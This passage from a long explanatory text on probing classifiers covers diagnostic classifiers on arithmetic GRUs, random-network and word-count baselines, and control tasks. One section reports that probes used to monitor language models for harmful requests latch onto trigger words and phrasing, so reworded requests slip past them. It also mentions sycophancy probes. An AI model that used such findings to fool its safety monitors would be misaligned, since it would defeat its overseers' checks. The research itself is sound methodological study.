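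Later teams adapted the tasks or examined how much the results depend on the setup. *SCWAD probing data*, which accompanies a 2019 study of sentence embeddings, includes close counterparts of the length, word-content, tense and subject-number tasks and adds one for passive voice. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) tests whether the ranking of seven encoders on nine probing tasks stays the same across four types of classifier and training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. Eger and colleagues had already recommended comparing only vectors of equal size and reporting results for both logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron.

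## Can a classifier show which procedure a recurrent network follows?

A probe on a sentence vector can show at most what the encoder has kept by the end of the sentence. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema instead used the hidden states after every word to study how a recurrent network arrives at its answer. They reasoned that if a network follows a procedure, its hidden state after each word should contain what that procedure would have in memory at that point.

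Nobody knows exactly what a network's memory should contain when it processes an English sentence. The three researchers therefore trained networks on bracketed sums, where each procedure for finding the answer gives an exact value at every step.

### The arithmetic language

Hupkes and colleagues used a language with words for the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus, and opening and closing brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, and the meaning of an expression is its value, so (10 − (5 + 3)) means 2. An expression with n numbers has 4n − 3 symbols, so one with nine numbers has 33.

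The network receives one symbol at a time, each as a learned vector of two numbers. Its hidden state has 15 numbers, and after the last symbol, a linear output layer computes the answer as a weighted sum of those 15 numbers plus a constant. The team trained 20 GRUs and 20 basic recurrent networks on expressions with one, two, four, five and seven numbers, 3,000 of each length, and tested them on every length from one to nine.

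Most of the GRUs generalized well. Their error rose slowly with expression length, including at lengths missing from the training data. The basic networks did worse, and three of them failed even on expressions with three numbers. The team analyzed the best GRU in detail.

With nine numbers, that GRU's errors were much larger on right-branching expressions than on left-branching ones. All the brackets close at the end in a right-branching expression, such as (3 + (4 − (5 + (1 + −3)))), and open at the start in a left-branching one, such as ((((3 − 1) − −5) − 4) − 2).

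### Looking at single units

Karpathy and colleagues had earlier found single units in a language model that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, so Hupkes and colleagues plotted each of their GRU's 15 units while the network processed a few expressions.

The values of the first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the next number had to be subtracted instead of added. But the output layer gave the twelfth unit hardly any weight, so it was unclear what that unit contributed. The last unit responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too, and the tenth might have marked how far the effect of a minus sign extended.

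Such plots are useful for generating hypotheses, but they are a poor way to test them. A person can inspect only a few expressions and may miss information that is spread over several units or mixed with other information in the same unit. With hundreds of units, the method becomes impractical. A classifier can combine all the units and be scored on thousands of expressions, but the researcher first has to specify what it should predict.

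### Two procedures for the same sum

The team specified two procedures. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, the procedure stores the result so far and the operator before the bracket, then starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, it uses the stored operator to combine the stored result with the bracket's value.

The cumulative procedure, which Veldhoen and colleagues had called "incremental" in the workshop version, keeps a single running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number immediately. A variable called the mode records whether to add or subtract the next number. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves a copy of the mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

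The table traces both procedures on (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), an example from Hupkes's 2020 dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*. Each row shows what the procedures hold in memory after reading another symbol. The recursive procedure also saves operators, which the table leaves out.

| Symbol | Recursive: result | Recursive: saved results | Cumulative: result | Cumulative: mode | Cumulative: saved modes |
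|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | + | + |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | − | + |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | − | +, − |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | − | +, −, − |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | + | +, −, − |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − | +, − |
| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | − | +, − |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | − | +, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | − | + |
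| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + | none |

After the symbol 3, the recursive procedure holds −1, the value of 2 − 3. The cumulative procedure holds 6, because it has computed 5 − 2 + 3. The 3 counts as positive because two minus signs apply to it, one directly before it and one before the outer bracket. Both procedures end with the correct answer, −1, so the network's answers alone can't show which it follows.

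### From a procedure to a classifier

Each column of results gives a diagnostic classifier a target for every symbol. From the frozen GRU's hidden state hₜ after symbol t, the classifier predicted the result as

r̂ₜ = w·hₜ + b

with the same 15 weights w and constant b at every position. This is strictly a linear regression, since it predicts a number and not a class. The team trained one such model on the recursive results and another on the cumulative results. A third, which is a classifier in the usual sense, predicted the cumulative mode.

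Hupkes and colleagues chose linear models because they wanted the classifier to read out information that was already there rather than "perform complex computations itself". That choice affects whether this experiment can distinguish the two procedures. Suppose a network followed the recursive procedure and stored the current result and the saved results in its hidden state. The cumulative total could still be calculated from them. After the 3, for example, it is 5 − (−1) = 6. Whether to add or subtract the current result depends on the saved operators, so the calculation multiplies one stored quantity by another. A linear model's weighted sum can't do this. A more powerful classifier, such as a multilayer perceptron, could learn to, and might therefore find the cumulative total in a network that never computed it.

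### Results

The predicted cumulative results followed their targets much more closely than the predicted recursive results did, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.52 over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers. The classifier for the cumulative mode had an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions with up to five numbers and 0.93 on those with nine. Always guessing the more common mode would give an accuracy of at least 0.5.

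The cumulative and recursive procedures often hold the same value, as they do after five of the 13 symbols in the table. Recursive results would therefore be partly predictable even from a purely cumulative network, so the recursive correlation of 0.52 doesn't mean that the network also keeps recursive results. The team concluded that a fully recursive strategy was unlikely and that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one.

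The fit was bad in several places. The cumulative classifiers did very well on left-branching expressions but poorly on right-branching ones. Under the procedure, right-branching expressions should be easy, because all their closing brackets come after the last number and the modes those brackets restore are never applied. Left-branching expressions need the saved modes. In ((3 − 1) − −5), the first closing bracket has to restore the plus mode, or the next minus sign would flip the mode the wrong way.

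In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues called this misfit consistent with the difficulty of using a large store of saved modes. In the journal version of the study, they called it inconsistent with the cumulative procedure, because that procedure doesn't use its saved modes on right-branching expressions. This is correct about the procedure as written, but the network may still have the difficulty described in 2016. Nothing in its input shows that no more numbers will follow, so it has to keep track of the open brackets anyway, using the same 15 values that hold the total.

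The misfit on right-branching expressions is also related to the network's mistakes. At the last symbol, the target for the result is the correct answer, which the GRU often misses by a wide margin on these expressions. A network that used the cumulative procedure but failed to retain the mode would produce the same pattern.

The classifier's predictions also changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas the procedure's cumulative total stays constant at brackets and operators and jumps at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the network integrates information more gradually than the procedure does. The readout may be part of the cause, because the hidden state has to change at a bracket or minus sign to record the mode, and a weighted sum of its 15 numbers stays constant only if the weighted changes cancel out.

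Veldhoen and colleagues also reported relatively high errors on the shortest expressions, in predicting the result when an expression had one number and the mode when it had two. They concluded that the network deviated from the procedure at least at some points.

### From predictable values to a procedure

The correlation of 0.95 is good evidence that the running total can be decoded linearly from the hidden state, but weaker evidence that the network follows the cumulative procedure.

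The network's output layer is linear, so the last hidden state must hold the answer in linear form, as in Alain and Bengio's image networks. Both procedures also hold the answer after the last symbol, so a classifier trained only on final states would succeed with any network that had learned the task, whatever its procedure. The informative states are those in the middle of an expression. Even there, the linear output layer favors a running total, since the easiest way to have the total in one direction of the hidden state at the end may be to build it up in that direction from the start. The network might also hold intermediate results that only a non-linear rule can extract, and the linear classifiers would miss these. The low recursive score is evidence against recursive results stored in linear form, but little evidence against other forms.

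On a fully left-branching expression, every bracket opens before the first number arrives, so the recursive procedure sets aside only zeros and its result equals the cumulative total after every symbol. The excellent fit on these expressions is therefore no evidence for one procedure over the other. The two procedures differ a great deal on fully right-branching expressions, but the cumulative fit there is poor. The evidence for the cumulative procedure therefore comes mostly from expressions that mix the two kinds of branching. These make up nearly all randomly generated expressions with nine numbers, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.52 is still meaningful.

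The experiment also compared only two procedures. The higher score shows which of them is closer to what the network does, but a third might fit better. For example, a network could take a shortcut by ignoring brackets and adding or subtracting each number according to the operator just before it. This shortcut would always be right on left-branching expressions and often wrong on right-branching ones, which resembles the GRU's pattern of errors. It can't be the whole explanation, because it would give 7 instead of −1 for the expression in the table, and would often make such mistakes on mixed expressions, where the GRU did fairly well. But the network could rely on something between the shortcut and the full cumulative procedure, and a classifier for the shortcut's running total would have helped test this.

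Different procedures can produce identical targets. Hupkes acknowledged in her dissertation that the accurate predictions of the mode didn't show how the network computes it. The network could save the mode at every opening bracket, as the cumulative procedure does, or only at brackets that follow a minus sign. Both procedures give the same mode and total after every symbol, so the original classifiers could not distinguish them.

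Hupkes considered the second method more likely because it would explain why left-branching expressions are easy: no bracket follows a minus sign, so the network has nothing to save. She tested this on GRUs and LSTMs with two new targets: whether the current symbol falls within the reach of at least one minus sign, and how many brackets still have to close before that reach ends. Classifiers predicted both very accurately for nearly all the networks. She concluded that the networks take a shortcut and save something only after a minus sign. These results make the shortcut more plausible but don't rule out the alternative, because a network that saved the mode at every bracket might contain the same information.

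She also looked at which units held the information. The classifier that detected the reach of a minus sign gave large weights to several units. But when she set all but one of its weights to zero, it still detected the reach almost perfectly, in both the best GRU and the best LSTM. A classifier may use several units that carry the same information, so its weights are an unreliable guide to how widely a network spreads its information.

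### The authors' warning about stronger classifiers

Hupkes and colleagues also considered applying diagnostic classifiers to the GRU's gates. The output layer reads the hidden state directly, so they thought a linear classifier should find what the network had computed there. But a gate's value affects the rest of the network only after a multiplication and a non-linear function, which suggests using a more complex classifier for gates.

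They warned that such a classifier might infer features that the network doesn't use. Each symbol enters the GRU as two numbers, which the weights then spread over 15. A flexible classifier can extract combinations of inputs from this larger space even if the network never computes them. Other researchers later developed ways to measure how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from what the classifier itself learns.

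In her dissertation, Hupkes suggested dealing with this problem by comparing several hypotheses instead of relying on one classifier's accuracy. The arithmetic study did this. Its comparison is more convincing than a correlation of 0.95 alone, since both classifiers had the same form and received the same hidden states. The comparison doesn't remove the problem completely, because one set of targets can be easier to compute from the input than another.

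Hupkes also noted that, even with a linear classifier, researchers can test only hypotheses they have thought of, and the classifier can detect information that has no effect on the network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the second point too.

A researcher can instead change the hidden state and observe the answer. In the example above, the GRU's state after the 3 could be altered so that the cumulative classifier's prediction rises from 6 to 8. If the network uses that total, its final answer should also rise by 2, from −1 to 1. If it uses the recursive result, raising that result by 2, from −1 to 1, should lower the final answer from −1 to −3, because the outer minus sign applies to everything in that bracket. The answer should therefore move in opposite directions under the two procedures. Hupkes and Zuidema used a related method on a language model in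 *Under the Hood*, following diagnostic classifiers with an intervention.

Later work on arithmetic also compared more candidate explanations. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the researchers trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used interventions at every layer to test whether an intermediate state held a single number, the sum of any two, or the sum of all three. They used this example to show the problems with explanations that fit a network only partly. The cumulative procedure is one such explanation, since it fits the GRU well on some expressions and badly on others.

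### Word boundaries in speech-like input

Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, also trained classifiers on a GRU's hidden states at every time step, but they tested for a single feature instead of a procedure. Their network had three GRU layers with 1,024 units each and learned to predict the visual features of a photo from its caption. It received the captions as phonemes (individual speech sounds) with all spaces, stress marks and pauses removed, so nothing in its training marked where one word ended and the next began.

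Gelderloos and Chrupała trained logistic regression to predict, after each phoneme, whether a word ended there. Accuracy was 88% on the bottom layer, 86% on the middle layer and 82% on the top layer, compared with 71% for always answering "no". They concluded that the bottom layer encodes a fair amount of information about word boundaries and that most of it is gone by the top layer.

They also trained the same type of classifier on the phonemes, without the network. It reached 80% with single phonemes, 87% with sequences of up to two, 93% with up to three, and 95% with up to four. The bottom layer's 88% therefore requires no more than a trace of the last two phonemes, and the top layer's result is barely better than the result from single phonemes. Without this comparison, 88% might have looked like evidence that the network had learned to divide speech into words.

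The network seemed to encode less about sound and more about meaning in its higher layers. Without training a classifier, Gelderloos and Chrupała compared how similar the hidden states were for pairs of single words with people's ratings of how similar the words were in meaning. The correlation rose from 0.09 at the bottom layer to 0.28 at the top, while the link to similarity in sound weakened.

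A comparison with the raw input would also have strengthened the arithmetic study. Hupkes and colleagues compared their two procedures with each other, but not with a linear model given only the last few symbols. Such a model could often predict the mode from the most recent operator, and its score would show how much of the 0.93 on nine-number expressions depends on the network tracking brackets.

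## Would an untrained network or simple word counts score as well?

A probing score means little unless we know how accurate a classifier can be without the network, or without the network's training. Gelderloos and Chrupała's comparison with plain phonemes showed why the first matters. Belinkov's review lists the usual comparisons. The simplest is to always guess the most common label. Some researchers train the same classifier on simpler input, such as fixed word vectors, and others train it on vectors from the same network with random weights.

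Untrained networks often do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that random layers made handwritten digits easier to classify, and Conneau and colleagues found that their untrained encoder beat averaged word vectors on nine of ten tasks.

### Why random weights preserve so much

The rule for a basic recurrent network, hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b), helps to explain this. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z. If the weights are small and b is zero, the hidden state is therefore approximately

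hₜ ≈ W·xₜ + U·W·xₜ₋₁ + U²·W·xₜ₋₂ + …

Each word contributes its own vector, multiplied by a matrix that depends on how many steps ago the network received it. The word "dog" leaves a different pattern if it was the previous word than if it came two words earlier. This doesn't require any training, because W and U only have to send different words to different vectors, and large random matrices almost always do. The sum mixes information about words and their positions but destroys little of it, so a classifier with enough labeled examples can recover much of it.

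Wieting and Kiela describe the echo state property, under which the hidden state depends only on the input so far and the influence of early words gradually fades. Engineers usually get this property by scaling the matrix U so that repeated multiplication by it eventually shrinks a vector. Wieting and Kiela also cite a 1965 result by Thomas Cover, that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a nonlinear mapping into a high-dimensional space. Engineers had long used both effects in reservoir computing, where they leave a random recurrent network fixed and train only a classifier on its hidden states.

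### Four training tasks and no training

Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on four tasks: English-to-German translation, language modeling, skip-thought and autoencoding. To isolate the effect of the task, they took all the text from the same collections of news and online news discussions and gave the networks similar architectures. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, except for translation, which needs sentence pairs and had at most 5 million. They also tested an untrained LSTM whose word vectors were also random.

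A multilayer perceptron then predicted the part of speech and the supertag of each word in about 50,000 newspaper sentences. There were 45 possible part-of-speech tags and 1,327 possible supertags. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it. In "The shopkeeper locked the door", the supertag for "locked" specifies that the verb takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence.

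Zhang and Bowman repeated this with 10% and 1% of the classifier's training sentences. The table shows the results for all the sentences and for 1% of them, using each encoder's best layer and best training set.

| Accuracy in % | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
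| Untrained LSTM | 93.8 | 79.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Autoencoder | 93.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 69.8 |
| Skip-thought | 95.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 78.4 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Language model, both directions | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM scored only about 3 points below the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points below it on supertags, and it beat every autoencoder. With 1% of the data, it fell below the lookup table, while the language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

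Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was identifying the neighboring words from the hidden state and memorizing which combinations went with which tag. For example, it could learn that "light" is a noun when "the" comes before it and "went" comes after. This takes many examples because there are so many combinations. In a trained network, words with similar grammar presumably produce similar hidden states, so the classifier needs fewer examples.

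To test this, they trained classifiers to identify the word a fixed number of steps away from a given hidden state, choosing from about 1,000 words. The untrained LSTM did better than every trained one. Trained encoders retain less information about neighboring words, so that information can't explain why they do better at tagging. This is good evidence that training adds grammatical information in a form the classifier can use. The evidence that the classifier memorizes combinations when it works with the untrained LSTM is only indirect, but the collapse at 1% of the training data also supports it. With that little data, tagging was more accurate from the LSTM's random word vectors (79.5%) than from its recurrent layers (74.5%), so the traces of other words in those layers were lowering accuracy.

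In the translation studies, lower layers were better for parts of speech. At least part of this pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training, because the untrained LSTM has it too, with 93.8% at its first layer and 90.3% at its second.

Reading direction also matters. A language model that processed sentences only from left to right reached 84.9% on supertags after training on 63 million sentences, slightly less than the untrained LSTM, which processed sentences in both directions. In the comparison behind the paper's title, a bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences beat translation encoders trained on 5 million by only 0.4 points on parts of speech and 0.3 on supertags.

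### Random sentence encoders and random speech networks

Wieting and Kiela asked how much training adds to a sentence encoder that already has good word vectors. They fed pretrained GloVe vectors into three encoders with random weights, each of which produced vectors of 4,096 numbers. The first multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, the second was a bidirectional LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, another type of recurrent network.

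Across ten downstream tasks, the best of three random encoders for each task scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above skip-thought, which had taken about a month to train. Picking the best encoder for each task slightly favors the random encoders, and skip-thought used older word vectors, as Wieting and Kiela acknowledged. Even so, most of the accuracy on these tasks comes from the word vectors.

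The results also support Eger and colleagues' advice to compare only vectors of equal size. On Conneau and colleagues' word-content task, plain averages of word vectors, with 300 numbers each, reached 87.5%, while the random projection to 4,096 numbers reached 97.1%. The projection can't add information about the words, so it must make that information easier for the classifier to extract.

Training helped most on tasks that depend on word order. Skip-thought beat the best random encoder by 6.5 points at detecting swapped words, but by only 2.2 points on subject number. InferSent is a partial exception, since it detected swapped words with 57.3% accuracy, two points better than the random LSTM but well below the echo state network's 62.9%.

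In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) ran the same kind of control on three networks that process recorded speech. A Transformer and a GRU network transcribed the speech, and a second GRU network matched spoken captions to photos. One classifier predicted the current phoneme from a network's state at a single moment. Another used a pooled vector for the whole utterance to predict which phonemes occurred in it.

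In the GRU networks, trained and random weights gave similar results at single moments but clearly different ones for whole utterances. The team's explanation is that a random GRU mixes each sound with the sounds just before it, which helps identify the current phoneme, but the random states largely cancel out when averaged over an utterance. In a random Transformer, every state blends the entire utterance from the first layer, so the scores don't improve with depth, and training made a clear difference in both tests. The team wrote that if they had used only the single-moment test, they would have concluded that learning had little effect on how the GRU networks encode speech sounds. They recommended always using a random network as a baseline.

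In more recent studies, untrained networks range from scoring about as well as trained ones to scoring near chance. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network that designs molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained network. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trained Transformers to follow a path through a permutation, hop by hop. Probes on an untrained version stayed within 0.008 of chance.

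This contrast probably arises because some properties take more computation to derive from the input than others. A molecule's size is almost a sum over its atoms, and random layers preserve sums well. Following a path requires looking up one item after another, which random weights are very unlikely to do.

### Test items that a lookup can answer

An untrained encoder can also score well because test items repeat items from the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) checked 17 probing data sets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. Each item is a word, a phrase or a pair of these, and the classifier receives only the vectors for it. They counted the test items that also appear in the training data with only one label, which a classifier could label from memory. The share was 97% for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, 87% in a data set of names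 and 62% for grammatical relations, but only 3% for relations such as cause and effect.

The 97% figure seems too high. Zhang and Bowman's lookup, which also guesses a tag for words that can have several, was right only 89.9% of the time on text from the same treebank. The 97% may be closer to the share of words that appear in the training data at all.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items from the tests and compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialized copies. On Penn Treebank parts of speech, a multilayer perceptron's score fell from about 97% to 84% with BERT and from about 83% to 49% with the random copy, so the gap between the two encoders grew from 14 points to 35. In 11 of the 17 data sets, scores fell more with the random encoder than with the trained one. They concluded that biased data explains much of the similarity between trained and random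 encoders in earlier work.

This agrees with Zhang and Bowman's result, since removing familiar test items and shrinking the classifier's training set both make memorizing less useful. But it doesn't show what the encoder gained from its own training. If most of the remaining items are words the classifier hasn't seen, a trained encoder has an advantage even without using context. Its vector for "locksmith" may resemble its vector for "shopkeeper", which the classifier has learned to label as a noun, whereas random vectors for the two words would be unrelated.

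In Zhang and Bowman's tables, the language model's word vectors alone scored 89.7% on parts of speech with 1% of the data, roughly two thirds of the way from the untrained LSTM's score to the full language model's. On supertags, they covered only roughly a quarter of the gap. A large gap between the trained and untrained models on parts of speech is therefore mostly evidence of good word vectors, while on supertags the trained encoder's use of context matters more.

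Removing the familiar items didn't always separate trained from random encoders. A linear classifier predicting whether two words in the Penn Treebank were grammatically linked reached 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the random copy. It received the average of the two words' vectors, so it could only add up a separate score for each word, which can't capture whether the two belong together. A multilayer perceptron, which can consider the words in combination, reached 86.7% with BERT and 80.1% with the random copy.

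### Probes for harmful requests

Developers increasingly use probes to monitor language models, for example to catch a harmful request before the model acts on it. These probes often score close to perfect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with seven language models in *False Sense of Security*. They trained a support vector machine, a linear-style classifier, on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. It scored between 98.8% and 100% on held-back requests from the same two sets.

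The same classifiers did very badly on other collections of harmful requests. One that scored 98.8% on familiar data scored 7.5% on HarmBench, and in the worst case the score fell from 99.4% to zero. On a new set of harmless instructions, they still scored between 79% and 95%.

A classifier with zero accuracy on a set of only harmful requests has labeled all of them harmless. It could still give harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones if its threshold were wrong for the new data. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, measured ranking instead, and trained on many collections while leaving one out for testing. With Llama-3.1-8B, their probe had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, where Wang and colleagues' classifiers for the same model detected at most 29% of requests. They also cite a 2026 study by Fomin in which moving to new collections lowered AUC by 8 to 16 points.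 Classifiers do fail on new data, but measuring accuracy at a fixed threshold, after training on one harmful and one harmless set, makes the failure look more complete than it is.

Wang and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which had no access to the language models and only counted words or short word sequences. These scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, mostly above 95%. Because word counts nearly solve this test, a probe's score on it doesn't show whether the probe detects harmfulness or relies on the same words. The team compared the two methods only on familiar data, so it's unclear which would do better on new collections.

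To test this more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the edited requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also mislabeled 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The team concluded that the probes had learned typical phrasings and trigger words.

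That is convincing for these probes, but the team also called superficial learning inherent to the method. Their training data is a more likely cause. If the harmful requests share a phrasing that the harmless ones lack, nothing in training makes a classifier separate phrasing from harm, whatever else the vectors contain. The language models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly when asked directly, so their hidden states probably contain better information than the probes used.

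David and Fomin improved their probe slightly without better training data. They added an instruction after each request that asked the model to classify it, and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. This raised AUC by up to about 4 points on new collections. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain doesn't come from words about attacks in the instruction. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

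*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports the same weakness in probes that predict a writer's language proficiency from an essay.

### Measuring the difference from a baseline

Training still adds accuracy in most of these comparisons, so a probe's lead over a strong baseline is the more informative figure. Several studies from 2026 report it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains the same type of classifier on word counts instead of a network's vectors, and also tries character sequences and prompt length. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat word counts by at least 10 points.

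The lead of probes over word counts varies a lot. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect answers that flatter or simply agree with the user. The probes beat word counts by only 0.01 to 0.03 AUC for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 with a language model's vectors and 0.83 with counts of words and word pairs. Sentiment often depends on how words combine, as when a negation applies to a word several places away.

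The sycophancy study interprets its result for Llama as a sign that the vectors contain information "beyond what is present in the text". The data processing inequality rules that out, because the model computes its vectors from the text. The probe's higher score shows only that the information is easier to use in the vectors than in word counts. A stronger text classifier might score as well as the probe. A probe can also beat word counts by using word order, without detecting the concept it is named after.

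Differences in percentage points can also mislead when scores are close to 100%. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the language model makes about half as many errors as the untrained LSTM on both parts of speech (3.0% compared with 6.2%) and supertags (6.9% compared with 14.6%), even though the gap is 3 points on the first task and 8 on the second.

A network can have learned something even when its probe scores are close to those of an untrained network. The trained molecule designer produces good molecules that a chemist could make, and the untrained version cannot, yet the probes score nearly the same on both. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* concludes that such probes are insensitive to what training accomplished and shouldn't be used as evidence of learned chemistry.

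A network's lead over its untrained version can also vary with the amount of data used to train the classifier. On supertags, the language model's lead was 8 points when the classifier had all its training sentences and 22 points when it had 1% of them, although the encoders were the same both times.

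## How powerful can the classifier be before it learns the task itself?

Suppose a two-coordinate vector summarizes a sentence in which a professor recommends a student or a student recommends a professor. The first coordinate is +1 if "professor" comes first and −1 if it comes second. The second is +1 if the sentence is passive and −1 if it is active. The professor is then the agent when exactly one coordinate is +1, a rule called exclusive-or. Examples are "the professor recommended the student" and "the student was recommended by the professor".

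If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression scores 50%. Its loss is convex and is lowest when every weight is zero, so it gives each sentence a probability of one half. A line placed to minimize errors instead would get three of the four combinations right. A multilayer perceptron with two hidden units scores 100%, because the units can compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), the same two numbers that made the classes separable in the earlier example. The vector contains one bit of information about the agent whichever classifier is used.

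The 50% score wrongly suggests that the information is missing. The 100% score can also mislead, because the network may have recorded word order and voice separately without combining them, leaving the perceptron to work out the agent itself. Hupkes and colleagues warned of this risk when they considered more complex classifiers for a GRU's gates.

### When a classifier fails

Some early papers took a classifier's failure to predict a property as a sign that the representation lacked it. Adi and colleagues did so but allowed that the information might be present in a form that isn't useful. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues as writing similarly that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". The exclusive-or case shows that this inference can be wrong for a linear classifier. It can also be wrong for a multilayer perceptron with too few hidden units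 or training examples.

A possible example comes from Conneau and colleagues. Their BiLSTM-max autoencoder scored only 17.5% on word content, compared with 88.8% for the untrained version. But it had learned to reproduce whole sentences from their vectors, so the vectors must contain information about the words.

However, it's unclear how well this decoder worked. The paper's appendix gives test scores for translation, parse trees and inference, but no reconstruction score for the autoencoders. The autoencoders were also trained on European Parliament debates, while the probing sentences came from novels. An autoencoder that reproduced debates perfectly might still lose a word like "eyed", so the score could be low partly because the information really is missing. Running the decoder on the probing sentences and counting how often it reproduces the target word would test this directly.

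The low score may also be due to the classifier, which had to choose among 1,000 words with only about 100 training sentences for each. The score comes from logistic regression. A multilayer perceptron did even worse, but it had at most 200 hidden units to separate the 1,000 classes, so its result is weak evidence that no non-linear classifier could do better.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked at the opposite problem, a high score that comes mainly from the classifier. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed. If "door" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, every "door" in the training and test sentences had that label. They called this a control task. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word from its vector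 and memorizing its label. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on layer 1 of ELMo, with sentences from the Penn Treebank. They also had probes predict each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the door", the head of "the" is "door". For the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: always pick itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The simplest probe here was bilinear, which means it scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a matrix of weights and then by the other word's vector.

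| Probe | Real task, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

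The large hidden layer increases the number of weights from about 46,000 to over a million. For parts of speech, this adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels and more than 21 points on random ones. For heads, the larger probes are clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure, and that a multilayer perceptron may be better for such tasks.

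They also tried several ways of restricting the probes. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a probe's values to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. Small hidden layers and the right penalty on large weights did. Training on fewer sentences worked for parts of speech but made the probes much worse at predicting heads.

Selectivity measures how much a probe can memorize, but a probe that can memorize random labels may not rely on memory for real ones. The linear probe's 97.2% already shows that parts of speech are easy to extract from these vectors, and the perceptron's low selectivity doesn't change that. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence that the probes behave differently. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the perceptron often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the treebank labels it as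 singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the perceptron was combining separate cues for plurals and proper nouns, much as a perceptron combines the two coordinates in the exclusive-or case. But the perceptron's extra flexibility also helped it recognize "rental" as an adjective in "rental equipment" better than the linear probe did.

Belinkov points out that it's less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences. Individual words recur across training and test data, but whole sentences rarely do, so if every sentence had its own random label, memorizing those labels in training wouldn't help on the test. Selectivity therefore can't simply be added to the results of Adi's and Conneau's teams.

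### Which layer of ELMo is better for parts of speech?

Earlier studies had found that probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from its layer 2. Hewitt and Liang got the same result, but layer 2 had higher selectivity. They also tested an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

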